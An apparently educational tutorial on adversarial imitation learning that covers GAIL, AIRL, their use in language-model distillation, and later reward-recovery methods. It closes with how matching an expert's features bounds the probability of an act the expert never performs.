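In Gleave and Toyer's derivation, the weights w are Lagrange multipliers. Each weight sets the penalty per unit of mismatch on one feature, and training adjusts the weights until the policy matches the expert on every feature. Ho and Ermon extended this from a short list of features to every state-action pair, so the reward can be any function of state and action.

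With so much freedom, a reward can easily overfit a few demonstrations, so they add a regulariser ψ(r), a penalty that makes some rewards more expensive than others. Their version of inverse reinforcement learning chooses the reward r that maximises

Σ ρ_E r − max over π of [ Σ ρ_π r + H(π) ] − ψ(r)

where the sums run over all pairs of state and action, and ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. The chosen reward makes the expert look good and the best rival policy look bad. Reinforcement learning on this reward, with the same bonus for entropy, then produces a policy.

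Ho and Ermon's Proposition 3.2 shows that this two-stage procedure gives the same policy as a single minimisation:

minimise over π: d(ρ_π, ρ_E) − H(π)

d(ρ_π, ρ_E) = max over r of [ Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ψ(r) ]

The quantity d measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are. It is the expert's expected return minus the learner's, minus the penalty on the reward function, maximised over all reward functions.

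The proof treats the problem as a game in which one player picks the policy to minimise Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ψ(r) − H(π) and the other picks the reward to maximise it. The policy player moves first in the single minimisation, and the reward player moves first in inverse reinforcement learning. Both orders lead to the same saddle point because the quantity is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward at that point, and reinforcement learning then finds the policy. The entropy term ensures that only one policy is optimal for that reward, so it must be the policy from the single minimisation.

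Corollary 3.2.1 covers the case where ψ is constant, so it penalises every reward equally. If the learner visits some state-action pair less often than the expert does, the reward player can gain without limit by raising the reward there. Only an exact match prevents this, so the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's. The corollary assumes that inverse reinforcement learning has found a finite reward. For a gardener whose behaviour never varies, such a reward may not exist, for the same reason that the weights grew without limit above.

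If the final policy is the one that matches the expert's occupancy measure, an engineer who wants only the policy can match that measure directly, without solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward.

### How the penalty turns into a classifier

Exact matching isn't practical in a large environment. A finite set of demonstrations leaves out most pairs of state and action, and exact matching would forbid the learner from visiting any of them, even those that the expert would have reached with another hour of recording. Ho and Ermon therefore looked for a penalty that tolerates small mismatches. The choice of penalty produces both the older methods and the new one:

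| Penalty ψ | Rewards it allows | What the policy minimises, apart from the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | Nothing, because the match has to be exact |
| Zero if r = w·φ with w of length at most 1, otherwise infinite | Linear in the features | Distance between feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng |
| Zero if r = w·φ with non-negative weights adding up to 1, otherwise infinite | Linear, with known signs | Largest shortfall on any one feature, as in Syed and Schapire |
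| GAIL's penalty | All positive rewards | Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy measures |

GAIL's penalty is the average of r − log(1 − exp(−r)) over the expert's pairs. It becomes very large if the expert's pairs get rewards close to zero. The form looks arbitrary until one substitutes it into the definition of d:

d = max over r of [ Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) r − Σ ρ_E ( r − log(1 − exp(−r)) ) ]

= max over r of [ Σ ρ_E log(1 − exp(−r)) − Σ ρ_π r ]

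Now write D for 1 − exp(−r), which lies between 0 and 1. Then r = −log(1 − D), and

d = max over D of [ Σ ρ_E log D + Σ ρ_π log(1 − D) ]

This is the training objective of a discriminator that outputs the probability that a pair came from the expert. The best reward against the current policy is therefore a simple function of the best discriminator, and the engineer no longer has to list features.

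The discriminator D that maximises the objective is ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). Substituting this back gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a constant. This divergence is KL(ρ_E ‖ m) + KL(ρ_π ‖ m), where both occupancy measures are scaled to sum to 1 and m is their average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) measures how badly q predicts samples from p. In Ho and Ermon's version, the total ranges from 0, when the two occupancy measures are identical, to log 4, or about 1.39, when they do not overlap. If each route counts as one action, the divergence from the gardener is 0.19 for a robot that takes the direct route on three trips out of four and crosses the flower bed on the fourth.

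Unlike the distance between feature expectations, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero only if the occupancy measures are equal. If the recorded state includes the robot's position, a good enough discriminator will therefore detect the trips through the flower bed, even though nobody specified that flowers matter.

### The GAIL training loop

Ho and Ermon label the expert 0 and the learner 1. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that most modern implementations reverse the labels, which agrees with the use of D here. With D as the probability of "expert", the procedure is:

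1. Start with a set of demonstrations, a policy network and a discriminator network.
2. Run the policy in the environment and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
3. Take a gradient step on the discriminator to increase the average of log D(s, a) over the expert's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the learner's pairs.
4. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), and estimate the total discounted reward that follows each action.
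5. Change the policy so that actions followed by high totals become more likely, with an optional bonus for causal entropy, and return to step 2.

For step 5, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The limit matters because the reward comes from a discriminator trained on the current policy's behaviour, and a large update could lead to behaviour for which that discriminator is unreliable.

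For the robot that crosses the bed on every fourth trip, the optimal discriminator gives the direct route 0.57 and the bed route 0. The rewards are therefore 0.85 and 0, and the policy shifts towards the direct route. Because step 4 adds up rewards over the rest of the trip, the policy can also learn to recover after drifting off course.

According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a key limitation of GAIL is that it can't handle demonstrations that mix several strategies. GAIL's objective does allow a policy to match such a mixture, since a stochastic policy can visit every state-action pair as often as a group of different experts does. However, the policy may switch strategies halfway through a task, and nothing in the objective separates them. One extension in the survey gives the policy an extra input that selects a strategy, and learns to separate the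 strategies without labels.

### What is left of the discriminator after training

When the policy matches the expert, the optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 for every pair they visit, so the reward −log(1 − D) is log 2, about 0.69, for all of them. On tasks of fixed length, training a new policy on this constant reward would not favour any of these actions over another. This is Ng and Russell's degenerate solution with a constant in place of zero. For pairs that neither the policy nor the expert visits, the optimal output is undefined (zero divided by zero), so the discriminator's values there depend on how the network generalises.

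In GAIL, the discriminator's reward reflects the current difference between the learner and the expert, and it disappears when the difference does. That isn't a fault if the goal is only to train a policy, but an engineer who stops training at equilibrium and keeps the discriminator can't use it to train another robot. AIRL deals with this by building a reward into the discriminator. An entropy bonus in GAIL leaves the policy a little more random than the expert, which keeps the discriminator's output slightly away from 1/2, but the remaining reward reflects the size of the bonus.

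A constant reward does affect behaviour in tasks that can end early. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding by Kostrikov and colleagues that a fixed positive reward for every step is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls. GAIL's reward is always positive, so some of its success on such tasks may come from the sign of the reward rather than from the demonstrations.

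### The experiments of 2016

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The other six used a physics simulator and included Ant, which has four legs, and Humanoid, whose policy takes in 376 numbers and outputs 17 continuous action values. For each task, they trained an expert with TRPO on the true reward. The imitators had no access to that reward and learned from between 1 and 240 demonstrations of about 50 state–action pairs each.

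They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning, feature matching with Abbeel and Ng's linear rewards, and the game of Syed and Schapire. All the policies had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units. The last two methods and GAIL had equal amounts of practice in the environment. The table gives the average true reward for some of the tasks:

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | Game | GAIL |
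|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Ant | 25 | 4,228 | 3,236 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 |
| Reacher | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | not reported | not reported | −67.2 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.1 | −4.8 | not reported | not reported | −8.3 |

On Humanoid, GAIL reached the expert's level with the smallest set of demonstrations, while cloning was still well short with three times as many. GAIL's average was above the expert's, but by less than the variation between the expert's own runs. On Ant, both linear methods did worse than a random policy, which scores about −70. More demonstrations didn't fix this, and more training probably wouldn't have either. The features available to these methods could not describe the expert's behaviour, which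 is the weakness the discriminator was meant to remove.

Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, was the exception. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse than random actions, which score −43, while cloning was already fairly good. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32. GAIL and cloning were about level with 11 demonstrations, and cloning was ahead again with 18. On the three classic tasks, Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always did better than the other methods, but in their own results feature matching was very slightly ahead in four of the twelve comparisons, so it would be fairer to call GAIL and feature matching tied on those tasks.

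GAIL needs few demonstrations but many steps of interaction with the environment. Training on Humanoid took 1,500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 75 million state–action pairs, while the smallest set of demonstrations contained about 4,000. According to Ho and Ermon, this amount of interaction is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the expert from the true reward. A physical robot could hardly practise for 75 million steps, and its early attempts would be close to random. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to save time.

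In the experiments, GAIL's policies earned about as much true reward as the experts, but Ho and Ermon did not report how closely their occupancy measures agreed. Two policies can earn the same reward with different behaviour, so the results support the claim that GAIL matches the experts' performance more directly than the theoretical claim that it matches their behaviour.

### Language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the environment adds that token to the text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give high probability to each token of an example answer, given the tokens before it. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, point out that this is behavioural cloning, and that practice is easy to arrange because the model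 can write as many answers as the available computing power allows. GAIL's need for a lot of practice is therefore much less of a problem here than in robotics.

The proposed method, alignment from demonstrations, compares distributions over complete answers. Let d_E be the demonstrator's distribution and d_π the model's. Minimising the forward divergence, KL(d_E ‖ d_π), is the same as supervised fine-tuning, because the log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. This penalises a model for failing to cover what the demonstrator does. Minimising the reverse divergence, KL(d_π ‖ d_E), instead penalises the model for doing what the demonstrator rarely does. If a robot takes the gardener's route on 99 trips out of 100 and crosses the flower bed on the other, the forward divergence is only 0.01, but the reverse divergence is infinite because the gardener never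 crosses the bed.

Computing the reverse divergence requires the probability that the demonstrator would have written the model's answer. This probability is unknown, but a discriminator D can estimate its ratio to the model's own probability. When D is optimal, log D − log(1 − D) equals log(d_E / d_π), so training the model to maximise this quantity minimises the reverse divergence. Sun and van der Schaar warn that because demonstrations usually come from people or a stronger model, the discriminator may learn to recognise who wrote an answer instead of how good it is. They also consider repeated adversarial training too unstable and computationally intensive for language models, and propose a method that avoids it.

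Other researchers have since made the adversarial version work. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) introduced generative adversarial distillation, in which the expert is a proprietary model that provides text but not probabilities. A smaller model, the student, learns to write answers that a discriminator can't tell from the expert's. According to *SODA* (2026), the student first goes through one pass of supervised fine-tuning while the discriminator learns to score the expert's answers above the student's. Reinforcement learning then trains the student on the discriminator's score. Ye and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter student became comparable to the expert, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation of chat answers, and that the method consistently beat fine-tuning on the expert's text.

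Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, studied how the reward shifts during this training. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student does the reverse. The optimal score, the log of the ratio between the teacher's probability and the student's, is 2.77 higher for A than for B. Every update to the student changes the correct gap, so the discriminator has to keep relearning it. Ma and colleagues filled half of each discriminator batch with the student's older answers. If those were evenly split between A and B, the gap in the example would fall to 2.01, so the reward would react less to the latest update.

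They trained two students of 7 and 8 billion parameters on about 192,000 GPT-5 Chat answers, and other language models judged the results on four chat benchmarks. Using the older answers added 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over the usual method, and the students finished 1.7 to 5.3 points above where they started. The stability has a small theoretical drawback. If the student in the example matched the teacher exactly while half of the batch still came from the evenly split older answers, A would score about 0.77 higher than B, and training would push the student past the match until the stored answers caught up.

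Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used expert answers to train models to reason. Their method, RARO, trains one language model both as a policy that reasons and then answers, and as a critic that tries to pick out the expert's answer. Compared with the best alternatives that also had no automatic checker, accuracy was 13.7 points higher on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and 8.2 points higher on a set of mathematics problems. In poetry, the model's win rate against the expert's poems, as judged by GPT-5, was 19.1 points higher. The demonstrations contained answers without reasoning, so the critic compared only the answers. The model's reasoning could take any form that led to an answer the critic accepted.

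In an earlier version, Cai and colleagues used a critic that judged one answer at a time. As the policy approached the expert, the critic's judgements became no better than chance, as happens with GAIL at equilibrium, and the noise made training unstable. They solved this by giving the critic both the expert's answer and the policy's, and adding a tie as a possible output. This critic provides a better training signal, but it can only score answers to questions that an expert has already answered.

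## Recovering a reward from the discriminator

Training a policy with GAIL produces a machine that acts like the expert, but not a description of what the expert was trying to achieve. Many researchers also want that description, in the form of a reward, because people can inspect a reward before a machine acts on it and reuse it in new situations. If someone closes the direct path in the garden, a robot that has learned only the gardener's habits has no basis for choosing another route, but it could plan one if it had the gardener's reward.

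Economists infer rewards mainly to reuse them. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the rate by much, so economists can't learn from past sales what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated their behaviour under other taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

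A neural network reward is hard to inspect because nobody can read preferences off millions of parameters. Rawat and Rust cite one attempt to address this, in which researchers fitted a simple choice model to a policy trained with a deep version of AIRL. A person can read the simple model's weights, but they describe the policy, and the learned reward only indirectly.

### Filling in the learner's own probability

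GAIL's discriminator learns only the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π, which is 1 everywhere once the learner matches the expert. But the discriminator doesn't have to learn the policy's half of the ratio, since a policy network can calculate the probability of any action.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, used this fact to turn the discriminator into a reward learner. Let q(τ) be the probability that the learner produces a whole trajectory τ. They put the known value of q(τ) into the formula for the optimal discriminator and trained the network to estimate only the expert's probability. For the expert they used the maximum entropy model, in which a trajectory with total reward r(τ) has probability exp(r(τ))/Z:

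D(τ) = (exp(r(τ))/Z) / (exp(r(τ))/Z + q(τ))

This requires only a small change to the code. A classifier normally passes its score through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability. Here the program first subtracts log q(τ) and log Z from the score. The discriminator is then optimal when exp(r(τ))/Z equals the expert's true probability of producing τ, regardless of how the learner currently behaves. Finn and colleagues expected this independence to make training more stable.

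### Guided cost learning and the three facts

They then proved that training this discriminator is the same as guided cost learning, a method for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning that Finn, Levine and Abbeel had introduced earlier in 2016. Guided cost learning addresses the difficulty of calculating the constant Z, the sum of exp(r(τ)) over all possible trajectories. A program can calculate Z exactly for a small map, but not for a robot arm with continuous movements or an environment with unknown transition probabilities.

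Guided cost learning estimates Z by importance sampling. It runs the learner, divides exp(r(τ)) by q(τ) for each trajectory, and averages the results. Dividing by q(τ) gives more weight to sampled trajectories that the learner seldom produces. According to Rawat and Rust, the method's other two innovations were using a neural network for the reward in place of hand-made features and training the policy for only a few iterations after each change to the reward.

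The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose all three garden routes have a reward of 0, so Z is 3, and the learner takes the direct route on 1% of trips and each of the others on 49.5%. A direct trip adds 1/0.01 = 100 to the total, and any other trip adds about 2. Of all 20-trip batches, 82% contain no direct trip and give an estimate of 2.0. A batch with one direct trip gives 6.9. Guided cost learning reduces the noise by adding demonstrations to the batch. If ten of the 20 trips are the gardener's, and the engineer has a good estimate of how likely the gardener is to take each route, the weights can account for the mixture of the two sources. The estimate is then 3.0 if none of the learner's ten trips is direct and 2.9 if one is.

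The equivalence consists of three facts. To state them, let m(τ) = ½ exp(r(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ), which is the model's estimate of how often τ appears in a batch that is half demonstrations and half the learner's trajectories. Apart from terms that contain neither r nor Z, the discriminator's loss is

log Z − E_expert[ r(τ) ] + 2 E_batch[ log m(τ) ]

1. **Training the discriminator estimates Z.** Setting the slope of the loss with respect to Z to zero gives Z = E_batch[ exp(r(τ)) / m(τ) ], which is the importance-sampling estimate from the mixed batch.
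2. **Training the discriminator fits the reward.** At this value of Z, a step that lowers the loss moves the reward's parameters in the direction E_expert[ ∇r ] − E_batch[ (exp(r)/(Z m)) ∇r ]. The weights in the second term convert the batch average into an average under the reward's own model of behaviour. Guided cost learning takes the same step. For a linear reward, ∇r is the list of feature totals, and the step is the feature-matching rule of Ziebart and colleagues.
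3. **Training the policy maximises reward plus entropy.** If the policy maximises log D − log(1 − D), then substituting the formula for D gives r(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). The average of −log q(τ) is the entropy of the learner's trajectories, and log Z stays fixed while the policy changes.

An engineer who can calculate the learner's probabilities could also train it by behavioural cloning, which is much simpler. Finn and colleagues argue that the adversarial route is better when the policy is too simple to copy everything the expert does. Suppose the gardener passes a bush on the left half the time and on the right the other half, and the robot's distribution over steering angles can have only one peak. Cloning must give both sides some probability, so it centres the peak on the bush. A reward function is easier to make flexible than a policy. It can give both sides a high score and the bush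 a low one, and a policy trained on it will learn to pass on one side.

### From trajectories to single steps

Finn and colleagues' paper was theoretical. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented the method and found that it learned very poorly. They blame the high variance of estimates based on whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory contains one factor for every step, so small differences multiply. If the learner gives each of the expert's actions 10% less probability than the expert does, a trajectory of 100 steps is about 38,000 times less likely under the learner. A discriminator can then identify the source of a trajectory with almost complete certainty without indicating which steps the learner should change. It also has few training examples, because 50 demonstrations are only 50 trajectories,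 however many steps each one contains. Fu and colleagues found that it easily overfitted.

Their own method, AIRL, scores one state and action at a time:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

The network learns f, and the program fills in π(a | s) from the current policy. No separate Z is needed, because f can absorb any constant. The policy's training signal follows in three lines:

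log D = f − log(exp f + π)

log(1 − D) = log π − log(exp f + π)

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π

As in the trajectory version, a policy that maximises the total signal maximises the total of f plus its causal entropy, which is maximum entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward. (One formula in the paper's background section has the policy's signal with the opposite sign, but the algorithm and the appendix have it right.)

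The single-step formula doesn't follow from the trajectory version. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, points out that the log odds of a whole trajectory are a sum with one term per step, and that AIRL uses a single term as a classifier by itself. An exact classifier for single steps would have to account for all the times and histories that can lead to the same state and action. AIRL therefore needs a separate justification, and the clearest one applies at equilibrium.

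At equilibrium the policy equals the expert's and D is 1/2 everywhere they go. The formula for D gives 1/2 only if exp f equals π, so

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s)

If the expert is optimal in the maximum entropy sense, then π_E = exp(Q − V) and f = Q − V. This is the expert's advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, counting later consequences. Because V also includes the bonus for randomness, the advantage here is never above zero, as expected of the logarithm of a probability.

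This f works as a reward. Since f = log π_E, maximising the total of f − log π means maximising the total of log π_E − log π, whose average in each state is −KL(π ‖ π_E). The maximum is zero, and only a policy that acts as the expert does in every state it reaches can achieve it.

The check also exposes a weakness, because it would succeed whatever the expert wanted. Rawat and Rust call the logarithm of the policy a trivial estimate of the reward, because it always fits the behaviour perfectly. Kang adds that it contains no information beyond the expert's action probabilities, which supervised learning can estimate without a discriminator. In this basic form, AIRL gives the engineer a reward that trains a robot to do what the expert did. Fu and colleagues knew this and added a shaping term intended to separate the expert's immediate reward from the reward it expects later.

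### A worked example at a fork

Suppose the gardener now varies the route, going left at a fork in the paving on 80% of visits. The learner goes left on 50%, and both reach the fork equally often. The optimal discriminator gives D(left) = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 and D(right) = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286. The training signal is log(0.8/0.5) = +0.47 for left and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for right, so the learner starts to go left more often.

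| Learner goes left | D(left) | D(right) | Signal for left | Signal for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.615 | 0.286 | +0.47 | −0.92 |
| 65% | 0.552 | 0.364 | +0.21 | −0.56 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

The signal fades as the learner's behaviour approaches the gardener's, as does the advantage GAIL gives to the expert's actions. But f stays at log 0.8 = −0.22 for left and log 0.2 = −1.61 for right in every row. The learner's changing probabilities affect only the −log π part of the signal, so the engineer can stop training at equilibrium and still have a function that scores left above right.

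For the gardener in the earlier examples who always takes the direct route, f would fall without limit on the other two routes, just as the maximum entropy weights grew without limit.

### What f means before equilibrium

In the example, f is constant because the learner and the gardener reach the fork equally often. In general they don't, and f then depends on the learner. *f-IRL* (2020) starts from what happens if the engineer trains AIRL's discriminator to its optimum against the current policy:

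exp f / (exp f + π) = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

Solving for f gives exp f = π ρ_E / ρ_π. Each occupancy measure is the product of how often the state occurs, written d(s), and the probability of the action there. The learner's action probabilities cancel, which leaves

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log( d_E(s) / d_π(s) )

The extra term is positive in states that the expert visits more than the learner, and negative in states that the learner visits more. Suppose the learner reaches the fork twice as often as the gardener. Then f falls by log 2, to −0.92 for left and −2.30 for right. The signal for left is now log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22, so even the gardener's favourite action gets a negative signal. This is useful for training, because the learner should be at the fork less often, but it is misleading as a description of what the gardener wants. Someone who stopped training here and used f to train another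 robot would be teaching it to avoid the fork, only because the first robot went there too much.

The difference between left and right is still log 4, or 1.39. With an optimal discriminator, f always ranks the actions within a state correctly, but its values aren't reliable for comparing states until the learner visits each state as often as the expert does. A robot that plans a route has to compare states, so interpreting f as the expert's advantage depends on convergence.

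Researchers have disagreed about what AIRL optimises during training. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) shows that with an optimal discriminator, the policy is trained on the signal log ρ_E − log ρ_π. Maximising the average of this signal minimises the reverse divergence KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E), and the paper concludes that AIRL does this. *f-IRL* replies that the argument applies to an ordinary discriminator. In AIRL, the same assumption makes f depend on the current policy, so f is no longer a fixed reward. The objection seems right. If the discriminator is optimal in every round, AIRL is another method for matching occupancy measures, and f becomes a reward only at the end.

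Fu and colleagues also argue that the discriminator's training step equals the step in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning if the policy is already optimal for the current f. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) finds that this condition is too weak, because the policy must also match the expert. The right reward is therefore a fixed point of training if the learner can match the demonstrations perfectly, but the argument does not establish that training will reach it.

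### The AIRL training loop

The procedure differs from GAIL's in the form of the discriminator and in what the engineer keeps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories, as in GAIL.
2. For every recorded state and action, including the expert's, calculate the current policy's probability π(a | s) and put it into the formula for D.
3. Adjust f by logistic regression, the standard way to train a two-way classifier, so that D rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the learner's.
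4. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward log D − log(1 − D), improve the policy on it with any reinforcement learning method, and return to step 1.
5. When the discriminator can no longer separate the two sources, keep f as well as the policy.

In step 2, the program must be able to calculate the policy's action probabilities, which GAIL's discriminator doesn't need. The reward in step 4 can be negative, whereas GAIL's is always positive. At the fork, a learner that goes left half the time averages −0.22 per visit. In a task that can end early, negative rewards might encourage the learner to finish quickly to avoid more of them, whereas GAIL tends to reward it for continuing.

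### The benchmark results of 2017

Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAIL and with the trajectory version on four simulated control tasks. As in Ho and Ermon's experiments, only the expert had access to the true reward. Each imitator learned from 50 demonstrations. The table shows average true reward over five runs.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |
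| Trajectory version | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

AIRL scored higher than GAIL on Pendulum and Half-Cheetah and lower on Swimmer and Ant, and Fu and colleagues call the difference negligible. This was useful to know at the time, because many researchers expected a method that recovers a reward to be less efficient than one that imitates directly. The trajectory version did no better than random actions on Swimmer and only a little better on Half-Cheetah. Fu and colleagues describe it as ineffective on everything but Pendulum, which is slightly harsh, since its score on Ant was about a third of the way from the random score to the expert's.

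These scores measure the policies, not the rewards. The policies were trained and tested in the same environment, which Fu and colleagues compare to "testing on the training set". A policy could score well here even if f were useless for any other robot, so they ran separate experiments on transfer.

People still use AIRL when they want to reuse a reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study that applied it to readers of serialised fiction, with the chapter text as part of the state. The researchers used the recovered reward to predict how readers would respond to different prices. They found that charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free would keep people reading and raise revenue.

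### Recovering a reward without the adversarial game

If the meaning of f depends on reaching an equilibrium, an obvious improvement is a method that doesn't need one. Several later methods learn the action values Q first and then calculate the reward. The step from one to the other is a rearrangement of the maximum entropy equations:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

IQ-Learn (2021) fits Q to the demonstrations directly, and Q determines both the policy and the reward. Kang shows that, apart from a penalty on large rewards, its objective is the log probability of the expert's actions. Adding any function of the state to Q leaves that probability unchanged, so only the penalty determines which of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well the method returns. An offline maximum-likelihood method from 2023 fits a model of the environment to the recordings, finds the best policy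 in that model, and adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations more probable. It has no discriminator, but it still alternates between reward and policy. GLADIUS (2025) trains one network for Q and another for the expected value of the next state, and requires the engineer to know the reward of one action in each state.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the alternation. The method first trains a diffusion policy, which generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. The policy learns which direction to change an action in to make it more like the expert's, and this direction is the gradient of log π_E with respect to the action. Since log π_E = Q − V and V doesn't depend on the action, it is also the gradient of Q.

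The program then trains a network for Q whose slopes match those of the diffusion policy, and calculates V from it. Matching slopes determines Q only up to a separate constant for each state. The program chooses these constants to keep the implied rewards small, and sets Q to zero in states where the task is over. Finally, it calculates the reward with the formula above, without ever training a policy against it.

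Chen and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a hand that turns a pen, and compared the learned rewards with the true ones on the same states and actions. The table shows the average correlation between them, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Correlation of values | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.77 | 0.85 |
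| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Online maximum likelihood | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Including the time to train the diffusion policy, the method took 41 to 69% less time than the fastest alternative on each task. On the kitchen task, it took 1.9 hours, compared with 9.6 hours for AIRL.

AIRL's results are respectable for a nine-year-old method, and they are better evidence about its rewards than the 2017 scores. Besides the demonstrations, the newer method needs recordings of a second, simpler policy, such as one that acts at random. Its rewards became less useful when Chen and colleagues cut the number of demonstrations to a half and then a quarter. It also depends on the diffusion policy instead of on equilibrium. When they substituted another kind of generative model, the recovered rewards were weaker, possibly because that model's slopes were less accurate and the errors carried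 through to the reward.

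## Why matched features limit what a policy does

Matching the expert's features keeps the learner's performance close to the expert's and also limits which actions the learner can take. For example, the robot will stay out of the flower bed if it matches the gardener on a feature that records entering the bed. Such limits are the main reason people value imitation for safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation learning against arguments that it could lead to human extinction.

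### An act the expert never performs

Choose an act, and let the feature φ be 1 at any step where the agent performs it and 0 at every other step. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so the feature expectation is

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = Σₜ γᵗ P(act at step t)

If the expert never performs the act, the expert's total is 0, and so is the total of any learner that matches it exactly. No term in the sum can be negative, and γᵗ is always positive, so the learner's probability of performing the act is 0 at every step.

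A robot can match the gardener's average trip time of half an hour by mixing short trips with long ones. But the gardener never enters the bed, and a robot can match that average of zero only by never entering it either, because no trip can have a negative number of entries to offset a positive one. Similarly, the gardener delivers the parcel on every trip, and no trip can deliver more than one, so a robot that matches the gardener's average deliveries must also deliver every time. If the gardener entered the bed on one trip in ten, matching would fix only the average number of entries.

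This argument requires fewer assumptions than the bound on value did. It holds even if the expert isn't maximising anything, the reward isn't linear, and the engineer has left out every other feature that matters. It also doesn't depend on the size of the gardener's penalty for entering the bed, which greatly affected the bound on value.

### When the match is only close

Suppose that the learner matches the expert on this feature to within ε. The expert's total is 0, so the learner's is at most ε. No single term can exceed the whole sum, so γᵗ P(act at step t) ≤ ε, and therefore

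P(act at step t) ≤ ε / γᵗ

The same number also limits the chance that the act happens at any step up to T. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive this kind of limit for robots that have to stay within a safe set of states:

P(act by step T) ≤ Σ P(act at step t) ≤ γ⁻ᵀ Σ γᵗ P(act at step t) ≤ ε / γᵀ

where the sums run from step 0 to step T. The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their chances, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because γᵗ is at least γᵀ for every step up to T. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the limits are:

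| Step | Highest possible chance of the act by this step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.27% |
| 300 | 2.0% |
| 500 | 15% |
| 688 and later | No limit |

The total alone can't give a better limit. A policy that performs the act only once, with certainty, at step 688 has a total of 0.00099, which is within the tolerance. A policy that performs it at every step from step 1,146 onwards has the same total.

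*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) relates discounting to runs that end at a random time. With γ = 0.99, a run has a 1% chance of ending after each step and lasts 100 steps on average. The discounted total is then the expected number of times the act occurs before the run ends, so a total of 0.001 means at most a 0.1% chance that it occurs at all. The limit is weaker at late steps because few runs reach them.

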